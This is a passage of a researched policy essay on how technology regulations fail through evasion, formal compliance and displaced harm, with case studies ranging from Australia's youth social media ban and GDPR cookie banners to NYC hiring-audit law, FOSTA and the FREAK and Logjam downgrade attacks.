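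Most of these children therefore never faced a barrier. The government has compared the restriction to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in one way, since few people would abolish the drinking age because some teenagers get beer. But a shopkeeper can look at the customer at each sale, whereas a platform that accepts a false birth date at sign-up may never check again.

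Poor enforcement does not explain everything, though. Of the children with accounts, 18.2% said that a platform had checked their age and got it wrong. Most of the children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms. Weak enforcement also counts partly against the rule itself if it was predictable. Demsetz's warning against comparing a real institution with an ideal one applies here, because a government choosing between a ban and some alternative needs to know what its regulator can make companies do.

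So far the regulator has moved slowly. In March 2026 eSafety acknowledged in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that platforms had removed accounts on a large scale, but raised significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In its compliance report that month, eSafety (2026) said it aimed to decide on any enforcement action by mid-year. In late June the government instead announced plans to double the maximum fine and to let the regulator demand evidence from platforms, app stores and age-checking companies, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The government said that platforms had by then removed more than 5 million accounts belonging to children under 16. That number shows little about how many children left the platforms, because children can have several accounts and open new ones.

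A Senate committee backed the stronger powers in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). More than ten months after the restriction began, the regulator was still preparing to go to court. In an interview reported on 20 October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five platforms. She said of the commissioner, "She's now using those powers to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The maximum fine had risen to A$109.2 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令*), though a November report still gave the old figure of A$49.5 million.

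The law also faces two constitutional challenges, which the High Court began hearing on 3 November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). A Sydney rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, argues that the law takes away young people's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and argues that it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Until the court rules, platforms have some reason to delay expensive changes that they may never need to make.

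### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Game companies had to check ages against national registration numbers, but a child could sign in with a parent's number or play on a phone, which the curfew did not cover. In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) used national youth surveys from before and after the curfew began to compare students young enough to be covered with older ones. They concluded that the curfew made no practically significant difference to internet use.

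Total internet use is a crude way to measure the effect of a six-hour nighttime gaming curfew, since a child who stops playing at midnight may play earlier instead. But the growth of mobile gaming made the curfew steadily less relevant, even for children who obeyed it. The government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the curfew, which ended at the start of 2022.

China went further, and from November 2019 limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also required players to register under their real names. In 2021 the government cut the limit to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

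In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 limits with records from games, so they did not have to rely on teenagers to admit breaking a rule. The records covered more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts. After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance that any change smaller than twofold was too small to matter in practice, so they did not interpret this as a real increase. They also found no credible evidence of a reduction, and an analysis of the stricter 2021 limits gave a similar result.

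This study covered billions of accounts, so chance is not the problem it was in the Australian study. But the records did not show players' ages, so the study could not separate children from adults. If children made up a fifth of heavy players and the limits stopped all of them, heavy play would fall by only 20%, and a moderate rise among adults could hide that fall. The study also had no comparable country without the limits. It is good evidence that the rule did not transform gaming in that part of the industry, but it cannot show how many children changed their habits.

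In both countries, much of what evasion there was probably involved children using an adult's identity. Checking a registration number shows that it belongs to an adult, but not who is playing. A child who lives with that adult can easily borrow the number, and stricter checks at registration don't make this harder. To prevent it, companies would have to check the player's face repeatedly during play, which is much more intrusive than a curfew.

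### Age checks on pornography sites

Many American states require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Louisiana's law took effect at the start of 2023 and other states followed at different times, so researchers can compare the states. Some large sites complied by checking ages or by blocking the whole state, while other sites, often based abroad, changed nothing.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to study the effect of state age-verification laws. To estimate what searches in each state would have been without its law, the study used synthetic control, which compares the state with a weighted mix of states that had no such law. The weights were chosen so that searches in the mix followed the same path as searches in the state before the law. Three months after a law took effect, searches for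 the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

This is clearer evidence of evasion than anything from Australia, because it has a proper comparison and shows people turning to particular alternatives. It does not show that the laws failed to protect children, because Google's data do not separate children from adults, and many adults would rather change sites than hand over an identity document. The percentages also start from different levels, so a 48% rise at one site need not offset a 51% fall at another. If the compliant site had 100 searches and its rival 40, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain about 19. But anyone who moves to a site that ignores the law escapes that rule, and perhaps any other rule about what the site may show.

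Results from Britain look more favourable. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began there, while some VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000%. These figures are compatible, because a service that grows from 1,000 subscribers to 11,000 has grown by 1,000% but may still serve only a small fraction of the people who used to visit the sites. Part of the measured fall will be visitors whose VPNs make them appear to be in another country, but a moderately annoying check may still have put off many people who were only mildly interested.

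The British figures also suggest that Australia's low VPN use may not last. Australian children had little reason to pay for a VPN while a false birth date was enough. If platforms start checking ages properly, the share of children who use one could rise well above 7.4%.

### Telling a hopeless rule from an untried one

Further surveys could settle much of the argument over Australia if they follow the children who lost their accounts and record how many stopped using the platforms, how many continued without logging in, and how many had an account again within a few months. The average change among all children is less useful because it mixes those the platforms blocked with those they never checked. eSafety plans to compare children who still have accounts with those who no longer do. That will help, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Comparing platforms that tightened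 their checks at different times would be more convincing.

If the restriction is merely unenforced, use should fall as checks become stricter. If children can always get around it, stricter checks should mostly shift them from false birth dates to VPNs, borrowed accounts and obscure apps, while total use stays about the same. The early data suggest, very roughly, a result between the two. If platforms had removed every account and a quarter of the affected children had given up, as happened among those who did lose their accounts, the share of children using restricted platforms would have fallen by about 12 percentage points instead of about 4. The drop could have been larger, because friends would have left together, or smaller, because the children who are hardest to remove may also be the most determined to stay.

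It also matters who can close the remaining routes. Platforms can look for false ages and for new accounts opened by children they have just removed, but only Parliament can restrict viewing without an account. Neither can do much about a foreign site with no Australian staff or assets, or about a parent who lends a child a phone. Most of the evasion that children reported in early 2026 was of a kind platforms could reduce if they had to, which is the best reason to think the rule has not yet been properly tested.

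Closing those routes can intrude on adults' privacy, however. A platform cannot identify every child without also checking adults, and it may have to ask many of them for a photograph or an identity document. An enforceable restriction could therefore still be the wrong tool if a less intrusive measure would protect children nearly as well. Some attempts to close one route also shift the harm to other people.

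The claim that a rule is not yet enforced needs a time limit, because without one no evidence could count against it. Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026, and eSafety scheduled its twelve-month survey for November and December. An independent review of the law must begin by December 2027, about when eSafety will collect its last planned round of data. If most children have faced a serious age check by then and about 80% still use the platforms, weak enforcement will no longer explain the result. If most have never faced one, the rule will remain untested, but two years of trying will be evidence about the government's ability to enforce it.

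## Rules that firms obey only in form

Formal compliance means doing what the text of a rule requires without reducing the harm that lawmakers had in mind. Many rules about technology require a notice, a consent box or an audit. Unlike a working fire sprinkler, these measures reduce harm only if somebody acts on them. Officials can check for them easily, often just by looking at a website, but a firm can post the notice, carry on as before and pass the check.

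Stricter enforcement does not necessarily help. Suppose a website would lose €40,000 a year if visitors could easily refuse tracking. A consent box that steers nearly everyone towards agreeing costs €2,000, and the fine for having no box is €500,000. If the regulator catches one offender in a thousand, the expected fine is €500, so the site doesn't install a box. If it catches one in ten, the expected fine is €50,000, so the site installs one. Catching every offender would achieve nothing more. But if the same fine applied to making refusal harder than agreement, a one-in-ten chance of being caught would be enough to make the site offer an easy refusal, because the expected fine of €50,000 would exceed the €40,000 loss.

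### How Europe got its cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies record what is in a shopping basket. Others let an advertising company recognise the same person across many sites and build a profile of them, which is known as third-party tracking. Since a revision in 2009, the European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 has required sites and apps to get consent before storing or reading anything on a device, unless the service strictly needs it.

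The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for that consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, through a clear action, and knowing what they are agreeing to. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR lets firms process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, but that exception rarely helps with tracking, because the ePrivacy Directive takes precedence where both laws apply.

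Websites adopted banners to collect consent, although neither law requires a banner. Each site designs its own or buys one from a supplier, so the firm that earns money when a visitor agrees also decides how to ask.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent boxes. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law. "Dark patterns" are designs that push people towards a choice that suits the designer. The researchers then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice sat at the edge of the page or blocked it. The figures are rough because the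 sample was small, but they suggest that a site's consent rate partly reflects its layout, since moving a button gives people no information about tracking.

### Tracking in apps before and after the GDPR

The law was meant to limit tracking, so whether tracking fell is a better test than the number of banners. *Before and after GDPR*, by Kollnig and colleagues, compared tracking in 958,270 Android apps from the British version of Google's app store in 2017 with tracking in 1,000,750 from early 2020, when EU law still applied in Britain. The researchers scanned each app's code for web addresses belonging to tracking companies.

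| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with at least one tracker address | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Tracker addresses in the median app | 9 | 11 |
| Tracking companies in the median app | 5 | 5 |
| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |

The researchers do not claim to know how the GDPR affected tracking. Tracking might have grown faster without the law, and the study included no comparable app store outside the law's reach. About a quarter of the 2020 apps had not been updated since the GDPR took effect, so their code was unlikely to reflect it. The method also cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful tracking, because an app that asks permission before contacting a tracker contains the same address as one that never asks.

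Earlier research cited by Kollnig and colleagues fills part of that gap. In a representative subset of the 2020 apps, about 70% sent data to tracking companies as soon as someone first opened them, and fewer than 10% asked for the consent that the law required. Most of these developers did not comply even in form, whereas the firms running the websites at least showed a badly designed consent box.

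### A browser setting, proposed and then dropped

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. It would have let people save their cookie preferences in their browser's settings instead of on each site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The browser would then have sent each site an automatic signal. Draft Article 88b would have required sites to respect the signal starting two years after the law took effect, and given all but the smaller browser makers four years to build it, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising. People could still have made exceptions for particular sites. California already recognises a similar signal.

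The proposal would not have ended all banners, since media companies would have been free to ignore the signal. But advertisers expected it to have a large effect. A study by Implement Consulting Group for Google estimated that a browser setting would cut consent rates by at least 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. The study used Apple's tracking prompt on iPhones as a guide. The privacy group noyb objects that the estimate treats the setting as a single switch for all advertising, although the Commission had explicitly kept consent for individual sites and purposes.

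According to noyb, only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, but manipulative banners get up to 90% to consent. Google's side and noyb disagree about the damage, but both expect far fewer people to agree once somebody other than the website asks. They also differ on how many would still agree. A 65% cut from a consent rate of 90% would leave about 32% of people agreeing, at least three times noyb's figure. Some of the lost consent might also be genuine, from people who would refuse tracking in general but accept it from a newspaper they like.

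The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed the browser signal from its draft of 18 June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributed the removal to intensive lobbying, and noyb named Germany, France and Poland among the governments that had asked for the removal. The draft still moved the cookie rules into the GDPR and required sites to accept a one-click refusal and wait six months before asking again.

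The position governments agreed on 21 October is more modest. It leaves cookie consent in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that need no consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page a visitor is reading. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany thought three months was enough. It voted against the text along with Austria and Estonia, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

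None of this is law yet. Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the two members leading the work as far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Nineteen campaign groups asked lawmakers in September to restore the browser signal, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. Parliament could still do so, but it would have to persuade the governments that removed it.

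### Was consent the wrong instrument?

Some critics think no amount of enforcement could have made consent work. A single banner may cover tens or hundreds of outside companies, and a visitor who wanted to understand them all would have to read their disclosures on every site. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York hiring law, cites an estimate that reading such disclosures properly would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Making the banners perfectly fair would not reduce that time. Consent also makes the tracking lawful, so a hurried click can leave someone with less protection than if the site had never asked.

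Others blame the firms and the regulators. noyb points out that the industry invented hidden refuse buttons and pre-ticked boxes, which the law doesn't require. Kollnig and colleagues call the lack of enforcement one of the key problems. Many data protection authorities have small budgets, and a large company answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters, which gives it a reason to locate where the authority is lenient. But the French authority has fined Google several times, so enforcement against a large company is possible.

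The evidence so far favors the second view. Nearly nine in ten of the banners in one sample fell short of the law, and most apps don't ask for consent at all, so nobody has seen what properly enforced consent would do. The layout experiment suggests that a clear refuse button would prevent a good deal of tracking. But the button would do little for people who agree without understanding, and people would still face the same question on site after site.

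A browser signal would spare people from answering the same consent question on every website, and websites would no longer write the question. Requiring sites to obey the signal would still be a binding rule, but it would work through what Lessig calls architecture. The main doubt is that Google both sells advertising and makes the Chrome browser, so a firm with a stake in the answer would still design the question for many people. The Council's list of exemptions would remove some banners, but sites that want to track visitors for targeted advertising would still write their own.

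### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, relies on an audit instead of a consent box. Since July 2023, when the law took effect, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor each year to check for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in American discrimination law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement, although other discrimination laws still apply to the employer.

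For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

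This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. More importantly, nobody outside a firm can tell whether the law applies to it, so a missing audit shows neither compliance nor a violation. The study's title refers to this problem.

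### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

The difficulty comes from the law's definition, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, but one that rents the same software, weights all three equally and never uses the score to overrule the interviewers does not. The score may still decide many close contests at the second firm, and a biased score would harm the same applicants. An employer can therefore avoid the law by changing a formula, or merely by describing its process differently. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions,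 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One posted an audit with a disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, or attract the attention of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

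This helps explain why the published results look so good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. The auditors were giving an impression rather than a measurement, and some employers may have replaced bad tools before publishing, which would be a success for the law. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But if firms publish mainly good results, the reports cannot show whether bias in hiring has fallen.

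Even a candid audit helps applicants only if they read it. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, but the students often failed to find the audits after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. No one has to publish the biases of human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids the software cannot tell whether the alternative is fairer.

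### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, and the law doesn't give them a right to sue. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance among the reasons.

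The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors could call them only possible violations, as one would expect when whether the law applies depends on how each firm makes decisions internally. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

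Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would probably produce more audits. It would not by itself make the tools fairer, because the law permits any audit result, and firms under pressure could still adjust the weight they give the score. Lawmakers could fix some of the law's weaknesses by covering every tool that scores applicants, creating a public register of audits and letting the city demand records. No one has tested whether the stronger law would work better than ordinary discrimination law, perhaps combined with better access to evidence for people who sue under it.

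### When formal compliance is likely

The risk that firms will obey a rule only in form is greatest when the rule requires them to take one step towards protecting people and leaves the rest to people with little time or information. A website visitor has to refuse the cookies, and a job applicant has to find the audit, understand it and look for work elsewhere. If most people will not do this, even an honest notice changes little.

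Firms are more likely to obey only in form when they profit from the harm and also design the required act. A website's owner has no reason to make refusal easy, and an employer has no reason to put an embarrassing audit on its front page. Giving the task to an outsider helps only if the outsider is independent. New York bars auditors from holding a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. *Null Compliance* cites research on pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and their outside auditors.

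Firms are more likely to obey a rule only in form when they can decide whether it applies to them, especially if no one can question the decision. The same is true when candid disclosure can lead to an expensive lawsuit and silence carries little penalty, because firms then have an incentive to publish only good news. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by limiting how plaintiffs may use published audits, but the limit would also weaken the threat of liability for firms that discriminate.

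Requiring a result instead of an act avoids some of these problems, but firms can manipulate results too. If New York set a minimum ratio of 0.8, employers would have a reason to choose the data, the time period or the stage of hiring that gave the best figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of their ratios for that reason, many of them for Indigenous applicants. A minimum ratio would not help applicants in these groups unless the city also found a way to measure small groups, for example by combining several years of data.

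## Rules that shift the harm or cause a new one

An employer that obeys New York's audit law only in form leaves job applicants about as exposed as before. Other rules change behaviour a great deal and still do damage. Some move the harm to other people, places or products instead of removing it, and others create a new danger. Such effects are easy to suggest, but they matter only if they are large compared with the harm the rule prevents, and their size is usually the hardest part to establish.

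### Closing the sites where traffickers advertise

Sex trafficking means using force, fraud or coercion to make adults take part in commercial sex, or involving children in it by any means. Traffickers mostly look for buyers online. For years Backpage was the largest American site for their advertisements, and it also carried advertisements from adults who sold sex by choice.

Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In April 2018 Congress removed part of that protection with a law known as FOSTA or FOSTA-SESTA. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if its operator recklessly disregards that the site contributes to trafficking.

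Prosecutors hardly used the new offence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's first three years. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) counts at least 11 federal criminal cases against the operators of such sites from 2014 to 2020, most of them under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) and The New Republic both reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA only once, when they brought the aggravated charge against the owner of the site CityXGuide in June 2020. But a footnote in GAO's report mentions a 2019 case in which prosecutors charged the basic offence and the judge acquitted the defendant on that charge. One person had sued for damages under the new law, and a court dismissed the case.

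The threat of prosecution can change behavior even when a law leads to few charges. Craigslist closed its American personal ads in March 2018, days after the Senate passed the bill, and named the bill as the reason. Many other operators moved their servers and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal. No single site replaced Backpage nationally, and buyers and sellers spread out across smaller advertising sites, boards where buyers review the people they have paid, "sugar dating" services and ordinary social media.

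This made trafficking harder to investigate. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate victims and traffickers after Backpage closed. Investigators had known how Backpage worked, and the company generally answered legal requests for information. The operator of a foreign site may ignore such a request, and getting the information through the foreign government can take months or years.

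Whether closing a site where traffickers advertise does more good than harm depends on how far it reduces the number of victims and how many fewer the police then find. Suppose traffickers advertise 100 victims on a site that answers police requests, and the police find 20 of them, leaving 80. If closing the site cuts the number of victims to 85 but the police find only 4, 81 remain, which is slightly worse. If it cuts the number to 70 and the police still find 4, 66 remain, which is much better. These figures are invented, and nobody has the real ones. Counts of federal cases can't supply them, partly because prosecutors had been bringing fewer trafficking cases since 2015 for other reasons.

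Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, so critics can't blame the law for the loss of Backpage's records. Supporters can't credit it with the seizure either. Senator John McCain, a co-sponsor, had said the bill would bring companies like Backpage to justice, but prosecutors closed the site without it. GAO concluded that nobody can attribute the later changes in the market specifically to the seizure or to the law.

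The market had also moved once before, without a new law. In 2010 Craigslist dropped its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and its users moved to Backpage, making it the market leader.

Sex workers' groups warned that FOSTA would put their members in danger. Advertising online lets sex workers screen clients before meeting them, and those who lose that option may go back to working on the street or accept clients they would have turned down. *Erased* (2020), a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, found that about 72% of 98 people who worked online reported greater economic instability after the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. These results are a reason for concern, but they can't measure the law's effect, because the respondents were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and Backpage had shut down the same week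 as the law.

In an early version of their study, the economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared cities as Craigslist opened its erotic services section in each, and estimated that the section cut murders of women by 10% to 17%. That is hard to believe, because if the whole effect came from safer sex work, at least that share of the women murdered would have had to be sex workers whom the site could have protected.

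The best-supported criticism of FOSTA is that older laws were already strong enough to close the largest site and prosecute its operators. The new offence added few prosecutions and gave the remaining sites another reason to move out of prosecutors' reach.

### Encryption weakened on purpose

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed with munitions. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the government wanted to delay the spread of encryption that its intelligence agencies could not read, and to use the licensing process to examine and influence new products.

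The limits applied to the length of keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message. Companies could easily export ordinary software only if it scrambled messages with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

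A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the public keys that two computers use to agree on a message key. In the common RSA system, breaking a key of that length means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a known number of about 155 digits. In the early 1990s, this took the resources of an intelligence agency.

Netscape was then designing SSL, the protocol that protected connections between browsers and websites and later became TLS. American servers had to support strong encryption for browsers at home and deliberately weak encryption for browsers abroad, so each connection began with a negotiation in which the browser listed the types of encryption it supported and the server picked one. The government relaxed the export rules in 2000, and a later version of TLS dropped the weak options. But software libraries kept the old code and some servers went on offering the weak keys,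 as *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains.

In 2015 those researchers found a way to use the leftovers against modern browsers. They called the attack FREAK, and it works like this:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for the old export version.
3. The server sends a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine signature.
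4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything that passes between the two.

Many servers kept the same short key for days, so an attacker could break it once and use it repeatedly. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that breaking a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. The vulnerable sites included the website of the National Security Agency, which had originally wanted the weak keys.

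A second attack, Logjam, followed within months. It exploited Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys, which relies on a large prime number that both sides know. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that two 512-bit primes served 92% of the popular sites that still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman. After a week of computing on each prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. The server's signature did not cover the type of encryption it had chosen, so even a browser without bugs could not tell that an attacker had switched it.

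| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| What was weak | 512-bit RSA key | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman prime |
| What let attackers reach it | Bug in browser software | Flaw in the protocol |
| Work to break it | 7.5 hours and $104 per key | One week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| Share of the million most popular domains' encrypted sites at risk | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Share of servers with certificates that browsers trust at risk | 36.7% | 3.4% |

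Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) tracked vulnerable servers after the announcement on 3 March. Among servers with trusted certificates, the vulnerable share soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, but among popular sites it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Green suggests this was because most of the vulnerable servers seemed to belong to a few content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other firms' sites, which could switch off the old encryption option on many machines at once. The remaining sites each needed their own administrator to do it.

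The export rules were not the only cause. FREAK also needed a programming error, and server owners had had 15 years to turn off the weak keys. But the error was dangerous only because there was a weak option to fall back on. The researchers showed that the attacks were practical, not that criminals had used them.

Some of the damage came much earlier. The rules exempted products that only checked a user's identity, but companies did not always know about or trust the exemption. Kerberos, a system for secure logins, could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the part that protected logins.

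The National Research Council judged that the export controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American companies made more than half of all information technology sales and few foreign firms sold ordinary software with encryption built in. Several years of readable traffic may have been very valuable to an intelligence agency. But the same committee noted that the major foreign powers used their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect. One survey had also found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Few Americans used encryption either, although no export rule stopped them, so some of the delay abroad was probably due to lack of interest.

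Better drafting could not have solved the central problem, because a key short enough for one government to break will be short enough for everyone else to break once computers improve, and nobody can recall the software that accepts such keys. If the aim was to read particular suspects' messages, weakening everybody's encryption was the wrong tool, at least compared with breaking into those suspects' devices. This is less certain if the aim was bulk surveillance, which has no obvious substitute.

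### Privacy rules and the small developer

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm nearly as much as it costs a large one. Suppose a developer must spend €5,000 on legal advice and new code to keep an app on sale. If the app will earn only €3,000 more, the developer withdraws it. If it will earn €30 million more, the cost hardly matters. A rule can therefore drive out some small competitors even if it applies equally to every firm.

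The GDPR seems to have caused a new harm by reducing the supply of phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

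The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so few people would miss most of them. The apps that never appeared may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the heavier burden discouraged successful apps as well as failures. Use of the newer apps per Android user also fell by 45.3%, so the missing apps would probably have been about as popular as the ones that did appear.

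It is hard to tell whether the GDPR caused all this. Researchers would normally compare apps covered by the law with apps outside it, but the GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. The figures for developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere, or something else was driving apps out worldwide.

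Several findings suggest that the law was the cause. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were more likely to leave: 29.7% did so within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Google had removed many apps for breaking its own policies, but mostly well before the GDPR. New apps also became about half as common in Apple's store, though the data do not show how many apps left it.

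The study's most quoted figure, that the GDPR cuts the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, does not come from observation. It comes from a model of what would happen in the long run, once every app in the store dated from after the law. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. In the model it depends on how many apps there are and how easily one can replace another. Roughly,

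*consumer surplus ∝ N^(1 − σ)*

where *N* is the number of apps and *σ* runs from 0, when apps are not especially close substitutes, to 1, when they are interchangeable. Janßen and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.361. Removing 47.2% of apps leaves 52.8%, and 0.528 to the power of 0.639 is about 0.67, which is a loss of about 33%. The full model gives 32%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If *σ* were 0.75, the loss would be about 13%. If developers can predict success even slightly, as the figures for popular apps suggest, the loss is 17.5%.

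That loss also leaves out the value of better privacy. After the GDPR, the average app asked for 1.32 sensitive permissions instead of 1.42. Earlier estimates suggest that each permission costs its user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year, so at 45 apps per person the improvement is worth $1.13 to $11.25 per person. Janßen and colleagues compare this with a loss of $28.74, but they have little confidence in that dollar figure, and scaling it down to match the 17.5% loss would bring it to about $16. Counting permissions also misses much of what the GDPR is for, such as the right to have a company delete one's data. However, the number of tracking companies in the typical British app did not fall between 2017 and 2020, so the privacy gains may also have been small.

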